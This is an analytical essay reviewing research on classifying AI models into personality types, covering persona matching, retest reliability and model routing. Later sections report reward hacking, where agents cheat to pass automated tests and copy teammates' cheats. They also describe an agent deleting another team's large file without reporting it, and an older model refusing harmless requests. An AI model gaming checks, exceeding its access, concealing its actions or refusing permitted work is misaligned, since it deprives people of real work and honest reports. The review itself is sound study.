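The AI personalities were also weakly expressed. Ju and Aral measured signs of each trait in the agents' messages, such as exclamation marks for extraversion, and found differences of only 0.12 to 0.17 standard deviations between high and low versions. If the scores are normally distributed, a randomly chosen high version would score above a randomly chosen low one 53% to 55% of the time. This makes large effects on the adverts somewhat surprising, although the prompts may have changed behaviour that these measures didn't capture.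 Ju and Aral suggest that quality suffers when a compliant AI doesn't challenge its partner. The chats offer little evidence for this, since agreeable agents pushed back in about 0.3% of messages to conscientious people and less agreeable agents did so in about 0.4%.

No direct replication seems to exist yet. Ju and Aral recommend one that tests a few pairings chosen in advance, and MIT Sloan says the two researchers plan studies in sales, engineering and healthcare. They also founded a company that sells AI personalisation, which is another reason to want independent confirmation.

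A related experiment gives little support to matching an AI's personality to the user's. In *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction*, Eder, Lechner and Jakesch (2025) had 1,000 people in the UK discuss a controversial topic with GPT-5, which played either an extravert or an introvert. These characters were much easier to tell apart, and an AI judge identified them correctly in 47 of 50 simulated conversations. Extraverts and introverts were about equally satisfied with the extraverted character, but introverts were less satisfied than extraverts with the introverted one.

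This could be another case where one option is good enough for everyone. Average satisfaction was 3.60 out of 5 for the extraverted version and 3.37 for the introverted one, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The extraverted version would be a reasonable default unless extraverts were clearly better off with the introverted one, which can't be determined from these averages. *Vibe Check* (2025), another experiment with a conversational agent, reports that likeability varied with the strength of the agent's personality, with median scores of 4.0 for weak, 4.8 for moderate and 4.3 for strong. Finding a good default may help more people than matching them by type.

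Eder and colleagues found a clearer benefit from matching opinions. People rated a model as more competent, trustworthy and persuasive when it agreed with them. But a user who likes being agreed with does not necessarily get better answers, so satisfaction is a poor substitute for the kind of outcome Ju and Aral measured.

### Users who change

Even a real crossover would be of limited use if people's needs changed between conversations. ChatGPT applies the chosen personality to all of a user's chats, including existing ones, so a personality that suits someone debugging code will still apply when they ask about a bereavement.

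Harry, Ngong and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* that a person's state matters more than their traits. They collected three posts, each in a different Reddit community, from each of 1,667 users. Software extracted psychological clues from every post, and GPT-4o used them to fill in questionnaires as if it were the post's writer. Depending on the extraction method, 72% to 74% of the variation in scores was within people, and the rest was between them.

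Taken at face value, this counts against a fixed match. If scores from two posts by the same person correlate at 0.26, someone above the median in one post has only a 58% chance of being above it in the next, according to the same-side formula used for Kolb's inventory.

However, the study does not show that people's states really vary that much. It compares communities rather than dates, so it cannot show how much a person changes over time. The variation within people also includes measurement error, which seems to have been large. When the two extraction methods scored the same trait in the same posts, their results correlated at only 0.06 on average.

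Harry and colleagues also sampled only three posts per person, and they acknowledge that chance inflates their estimate of the variation between people. If they did not correct for this, even random scores would appear to show stable differences. The average of three random scores has a third of the variance of a single score, so differences between people would appear to account for (1/3)/(1/3 + 1), or 25%, of the total variation. Their estimates for the 26 traits were all between 25% and 31%, suspiciously close to what random scores would produce.

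Their persona types give a similar result. They used k-means to sort the posts into six archetypes, such as Driven-Assertive and Distressed-Vulnerable, and only 5.3% of users had all three of their posts in the same archetype. Random assignment to six equally common archetypes would give 2.8%.

The scores carried some information, since posts in a community about suicide showed more neuroticism than posts in a general one, as expected. But subtracting each community's average hardly changed the share of variation that was within people, which went from 72.7% to 73.4%. Most of that variation must therefore come from something else, such as the subject of the post, the writer's mood or measurement error. Whatever the cause, a profile based on one post would be a poor guide for choosing an assistant for the writer a week later.

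Harry and colleagues also conclude that models are "state-blind" because their answers hardly differed between the six archetypes. But they used the system prompt to tell the model to be the person described. The experiment therefore tested how well a model plays a character, and is weak evidence of whether the model would adapt to an anxious user.

There is more direct evidence that people want different behaviour for different tasks. In *From Fixed to Flexible*, Jayasiriwardene, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave 60 people a chatbot with sliders for eight traits and asked them to discuss a stressful deadline, a nightmare and a difficult team project. For the deadline, 47% chose high settings for five traits, including warmth and liveliness, while 38% wanted little except helpfulness. For the team project, 58% chose an assistant that was helpful and polite but otherwise more muted.

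Helpfulness was the most valued trait in all three tasks, so a helpful default would already give users part of what they want. The study reports results for groups and does not show how much each person's choices changed between tasks. Participants trusted this chatbot more than they trusted AI in general, but all of them had sliders to adjust its personality. Without a comparison group using a fixed personality, the higher trust could have come from the chatbot itself rather than the sliders.

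### Choosing a model for a task

Companies face a similar choice when they use several models. Sonar invited readers to think about which coding personality they were hiring, but a company could also compare the models' scores on its own kind of work. Or it could use a router, software that predicts how well each model will handle a request, then sends the request to the best one or to the cheapest one that should do well enough. A learned router bases these predictions on records of which models succeeded with earlier requests.

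The crossover test applies here too, with tasks in place of learners. Suppose half of a company's requests are simple questions and half are coding problems, and two models have these invented success rates:

| Model | Simple questions | Coding problems | Cost per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 70% | 1 cent |
| B | 88% | 80% | 10 cents |

Using B for everything gives 84% success at 10 cents per request. Sending simple questions to A and coding problems to B gives 85% at 5.5 cents. The crossover adds only one percentage point, so the main benefit is the lower cost. This is close to the exception Pashler and colleagues allowed for expensive teaching methods.

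A real router will sometimes misjudge a request. If it sends a share *e* of each kind to the wrong model, the success rate falls to 85 − 6*e* percent. The router still succeeds more often than B if it misroutes fewer than one request in six. Its cost stays at 5.5 cents because the two kinds of mistake cancel out in cost.

People could reach the same decision using names. If A were called the "efficient generalist" and B the "senior architect", most people would probably send the coding problems to B. But they couldn't tell from the names that A is slightly better at simple questions, or whether B's advantage in coding is worth nine cents a request. If an update raised B to 91% on simple questions, B would become the more accurate choice for everything, but its name might well stay the same.

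A fair test would compare four ways of choosing a model for the same new requests: using one model for everything, going by persona labels, going by measured scores, and using a learned router. Researchers would fix each rule in advance, then compare success rates and costs. Jeong and Sonar measured the models they labelled, but did not test whether people who chose by those labels got better results. Persona labels would be worth using only if choosing by them worked better than using the best single model for everything. To replace the scores, they would also have to work nearly as well, or save enough effort to make up for the difference.

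## How people and models differ as things to classify

Most methods for sorting AI models into types come from research on people. Some work better on models, because an evaluator can repeat a test thousands of times and control almost everything about it. Others work worse, because only dozens of models are widely used, many of them are closely related, and a few words in a prompt can change how a model behaves.

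### Four kinds of retest

People change between sittings whether or not the tester wants them to. A model in a new conversation does not, unless its software saves memories, so the evaluator has to decide what to change between the two tests, and "retest" can mean at least four things:

| What changes | Nearest human equivalent | What a different score suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Only the random choice of tokens | None | Too few runs |
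| The questions or their wording | A second version of the same test | The score depends on the particular questions |
| The instructions, setting or earlier messages | Testing someone at work, then at home | Behaviour depends on the situation |
| The version of the model | Testing a close relative | The old label is out of date |

Random variation is the easiest problem to solve, because a model can be tested on many more tasks. The imaginary model that checks with the user 55% of the time got the same name in two rounds of 20 tasks only about half the time. Over 2,000 tasks, it would check about 1,100 times, give or take 22, so it would almost never fall below half. A typology of models has an advantage here, since no student would sit a learning-style inventory 100 times.

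However, those 2,000 tasks must all be different. Suppose the model checks 95% of the time on half of all possible tasks and 15% of the time on the other half. If an evaluator picks *k* tasks at random and runs each one *n* times, the variance of the measured rate is 0.16/*k* + 0.0875/(*kn*). The first term comes from the choice of tasks and the second from chance differences between runs of the same task.

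| Test | Total runs | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| 20 tasks, once each | 20 | 11 percentage points |
| 20 tasks, 100 times each | 2,000 | 9 percentage points |
| 2,000 tasks, once each | 2,000 | 1 percentage point |

Repeating the same 20 tasks 100 times hardly helps, because it only measures more precisely how the model behaves on those 20 tasks. Contreras ran into the same problem when the question format changed. Evaluators can reduce it by writing many versions of each question and averaging the results, which costs much less with models than with people.

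If a new version of a model scores differently from the old one, the test may still be working properly, just as it could be if two sisters got different results. The two versions are easy to confuse when a company gives them the same name, as Anthropic did with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

### Why human and model retests are hard to compare

In *A comparative study of large language models and human personality traits*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave personality questionnaires repeatedly to people and to models. The models' scores varied significantly more between sittings than people's did, and were more easily influenced by the input. In a second experiment, rewording the items also made the models' answers inconsistent. The researchers concluded that a model's personality depends on the input rather than being fixed, as a person's is.

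If this is right, it counts against giving models a single type. But "more variable" can mean different things depending on whether one looks at variances or correlations. If *B* is the variance between respondents' long-run averages and *W* is the variance of one respondent's scores from sitting to sitting, the retest correlation is

*r* = *B*/(*B* + *W*).

Suppose people's averages on a five-point scale have a standard deviation of 0.7, and each person's score varies between sittings with a standard deviation of 0.35. The retest correlation is then 0.49/(0.49 + 0.1225), or 0.80. Now suppose models' averages have a standard deviation of only 0.2, and each model's score varies between sittings with the same standard deviation. Their retest correlation is 0.50. Each model is steadier than each person, but the models have the lower correlation because they are more alike. A researcher could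 raise the models' correlation by adding a few very unusual models, without making any of the others steadier.

Variances are hard to compare between people and models because the researcher partly chooses a model's variance by setting its temperature, and people have no such setting. To make a fair comparison, the researcher would have to report which kind of retest they used for the models and how much the models differed to begin with.

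### Settings, events and teammates

In *PTCBENCH*, Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026) separated retests under the same conditions from retests in different situations. They gave a Big Five questionnaire to four models and two agent systems. Under neutral conditions, scores barely changed over five trials. The researchers then placed each system in one of 12 situations, six of them places, such as a bar or a workplace, and six of them life events, such as marriage or losing a job. They collected 39,240 trait records in total.

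Changing the situation moved the scores much more than repeating the questionnaire had. On a scale with a maximum of 60, some of Gemini 2.0 Flash's scores rose by up to 10 points in situations set in a vehicle or on a campus, and some of Claude Sonnet 4's rose by more than 7 in a bar. Divorce and unemployment produced the largest changes. A label based on the neutral questionnaire would therefore have been very repeatable but still wrong in some of these situations.

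Yu and colleagues tested four models alone, along with two agent systems, AutoGen and CAMEL, that ran on one of those models, GPT-4o-mini. When the location changed, GPT-4o-mini's conscientiousness score typically fell by about 2 points, while AutoGen's fell by nearly 20 in several locations, enough to take a high score below the middle of the scale. A type assigned to GPT-4o-mini would therefore not have described AutoGen, even though the two had the same weights.

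These are still questionnaire answers, and the prompts included an instruction to take the situation into account. Models have never been to a bar or lost a job, so a model that follows the instruction will probably answer as a person in that situation would. The results are better evidence that context can change how a model describes itself than that it changes what the model does for a customer.

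Yu and colleagues also compare the effect of location with published data on people. They report average shifts of 0.32 to 0.80 for people and 0.02 to 0.08 for the four models, and conclude that the models shifted less. But averages that small are hard to reconcile with changes of 7 or 10 points, and the human and model figures may not be on the same scale, so the study doesn't settle whether people or models are more sensitive to their surroundings.

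The evidence about behaviour is better. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on reward hacking, which means cheating on a task to pass an automated check. The experiments used 20,111 agents and six frontier models. When Vaid told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they could see anyone else's work. Among those who saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% cheated. After an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% of agents cheated.

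The effect also carried over to other work. When agents got a new problem with no record of their teammates' work, 70% of those that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. An evaluator who tested such an agent alone might reasonably call it honest, but that label could be wrong as soon as the agent joined a team. The percentages combine six models, so some models may resist the effect better than others.

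Ordinary use can have a similar but weaker effect. Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages*, from July 2026, analysed 309,815 conversations in 20 languages. It allowed for the task, the topic and the values the user expressed, and found that Claude showed more warmth in Hindi and Arabic, and more concern for accuracy in English and Russian. Anthropic points out that two people who asked about the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian, might get different impressions of its quality.

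People also behave differently at work and at home, and Kolb used this to defend his low retest correlations. Sensitivity to context makes a single type less accurate, but it is much easier to measure in models than in people, because an evaluator can change one sentence of a model's prompt and keep everything else the same.

### Relatives in the sample

The study of human personality clusters had more than 1.5 million participants, so no single family could have produced a cluster by itself. With models, this can easily happen. Suppose three companies have each released three models, and an evaluator counts how often each model checks with the user over 100 tasks:

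| Company | First model | Second model | Third model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 18 | 20 | 22 |
| B | 48 | 50 | 52 |
| C | 78 | 80 | 82 |

K-means finds three tight clusters here, with an average silhouette score of 0.91, well above the 0.62 for the five Moltbook personas. But if we keep only the second model from each company, the scores are 20, 50 and 80, which are evenly spaced and show no clusters. An analyst who did not know which company had made each model could mistake the three companies for three persona types and call them Pioneers, Moderates and Guardians. A psychologist who tested three sets of triplets could make the same mistake.

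The clusters might still help someone choosing between these nine models, but they are poor evidence that a fourth company's model will belong to one of the three types, because nothing in the data makes a score of 35 or 65 unlikely.

A sample of related models also contains less information than its size suggests. If 80 models come in families of five, and the scores of two members of the same family correlate at 0.6, the usual formula gives an effective sample size of 80/(1 + 4 × 0.6), or about 24 independent models. This figure applies to estimating an average, and other calculations would give somewhat different numbers. Running the same 80 models more times would not help, because it would only make the scores for the same 16 families more precise.

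Related models resemble each other more on some measures than on others. In *Stress-testing model specs reveals character differences among language models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) gave 12 models from four companies over 300,000 requests in which two values conflicted. One request was about whether an internet provider should charge poorer communities less, which set social equity against business effectiveness. The researchers then scored how strongly each answer favoured or opposed each value.

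The companies' models differed clearly on some values. Claude models consistently gave more weight to ethical responsibility, while OpenAI's tended to favour efficiency. On other values, including business effectiveness and social equity, models differed but not clearly by company. Claude models were the most cautious group overall, but caution varied within the group. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes refused harmless requests, which later Claude models did much less often. Claude models did most of the scoring, and the list of values came from Claude's conversations, so the study may detect Claude's distinctive traits better than those of other models.

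Anthropic's analysis of real conversations compared Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, three models from the same family. It scored each conversation on four axes, one of which ran from deference to caution. Opus 4.7's average was 0.24 standard deviations towards caution and Sonnet 4.6's was 0.14 towards deference, a gap of 0.38. If the scores are roughly normal, a random conversation with Opus 4.7 would be more cautious than a random one with Sonnet 4.6 about 61% of the time.

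With about 103,000 conversations per model, the standard error of each average is roughly 0.003 standard deviations, so the two models almost certainly differ on average. But most of the variation is between conversations, and repetition doesn't reduce it. Someone who knew only which model they were using would often be wrong about how cautious its next answer would be. The four axes together account for only 15% of the variation in the values Claude expressed.

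### What a company's name predicts

If models from one company were always similar, buyers could use the company's name as a type. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security startup Gray Swan launched in December 2026, shows how well this works for reward hacking, where agents cheat while doing ordinary tasks. Its benchmark scores 20 models by the share of runs in which each one cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios.

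*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario in which an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using, then finished without reporting it. According to Faisal, the seven models with the lowest scores all came from OpenAI or Anthropic, so for those two companies, the company name was a useful guide to how often a model cheated. The two newest OpenAI models on the tracker, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, cheated in 0.8% and 1.1% of runs.

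For Google, one model's cheating rate was almost useless for predicting another's. Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. This gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. It is about five standard errors even if we count only the 25 scenarios, and not the repeated runs of each one, as independent.

The two models belong to different generations, and behaviour can drift between generations, as the six behavioural factors did. A buyer who relies on the company's name cannot allow for this. A narrower label, such as "Gemini 4", may work better, though Gemini 4 Hydrogen cheated in 18.6% of runs, more than twice Neon's rate. By the same cautious calculation, that gap is only about one standard error, so Hydrogen and Neon could be more alike than they seem.

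These figures also come from one set of scenarios. Given Vaid's results, a model that cheats in 8% of runs on this benchmark may cheat at a different rate in a team where other agents' cheats are visible.

### Could models form real types?

Models may fall into clear types even though researchers have not found clear types of human personality. People's traits vary gradually, probably because many small influences add up. Models are manufactured, and manufactured things often come in distinct kinds. Vans and sports cars are both common, for example, but few vehicles are halfway between because few customers want one. If companies trained some models to be terse coding agents and others to be warm companions, with little demand for anything in between, a histogram of warmth could have two real peaks.

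Models have other features that should suit a typology. Every copy of a model has the same weights, so a correct label for one deployed model would apply to millions of conversations with the same settings and instructions, whereas a psychologist who tests one person learns only about that person. Related models often share data and training methods, which could plausibly give them common traits.

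Developers also design characters for their models. Anthropic's *Alignment* page lists developing an ideal persona for Claude as part of its alignment team's work. Researchers who classify people have to infer the types, because nobody designed the people they study. With a model, the company can state the intended character in advance, and others can test whether the model has it.

There is some evidence that training a model on a written description of behaviour can make it behave that way. Marks and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained a model on many versions of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin answers in German. When they later told the model to respond as Pangolin, it answered in German, although the training had contained no examples of it doing so. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents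 discussing a specification, a developer's written statement of how a model should behave. Two models then received identical alignment training but ended up with different values, because their earlier documents had discussed different specifications.

That result supports the idea that written characters matter, but it weakens the argument from shared training. Two models can share most of their training and still end up with different values because one earlier stage differed. Inferring a model's character from related models requires knowing which training stages they shared, and companies rarely publish that information in full.

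Fixed weights are weaker evidence for separate types of model than they first appear. Each person also has a nearly unique set of genes, but this has not produced separate personality types. Kaplan's gradual changes to Qwen3.5-9B show that models can be made to fall between types. If there are gaps between current models, they probably reflect what companies have chosen to build, and the next release could fill one. A typology of vans and sports cars has the same limitation, but it would go out of date more slowly because car makers do not replace most of their range every year.

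A company does not always get the character it writes. Marks and colleagues describe a Claude model running a vending machine business that told a customer it would deliver products in person, wearing a navy blazer and a red tie. They also report that Claude models express distress at repeated harmful requests, though they know of nothing in the later training that directly encourages this. On their account, the Assistant inherits such habits from human characters, so it may have traits that no one planned.

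A character can also fail to appear outside the situations its developers trained it for. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is a general judgement, but Lindsey works at a company that has spent years on its model's character and would presumably like that work to succeed. Poor generalisation is a serious objection to persona types, because a type has to describe behaviour in situations that no one has tested yet.

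The objection applies more to some kinds of training than to others. In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Anthropic reports that fictional stories about AI systems behaving admirably improved Claude's alignment on tests that looked nothing like the stories. Documents about Claude's constitution, the company's statement of how Claude should behave, also improved it. Examples of good behaviour were often not enough by themselves, and teaching the model to explain why some actions were better than others was more effective. Two companies could therefore write the same description of a careful, honest assistant but train their models to fit it in different ways. One model might keep to the description in unfamiliar work while the other did so only in conversations like its training examples, yet the description would give both the same persona type.
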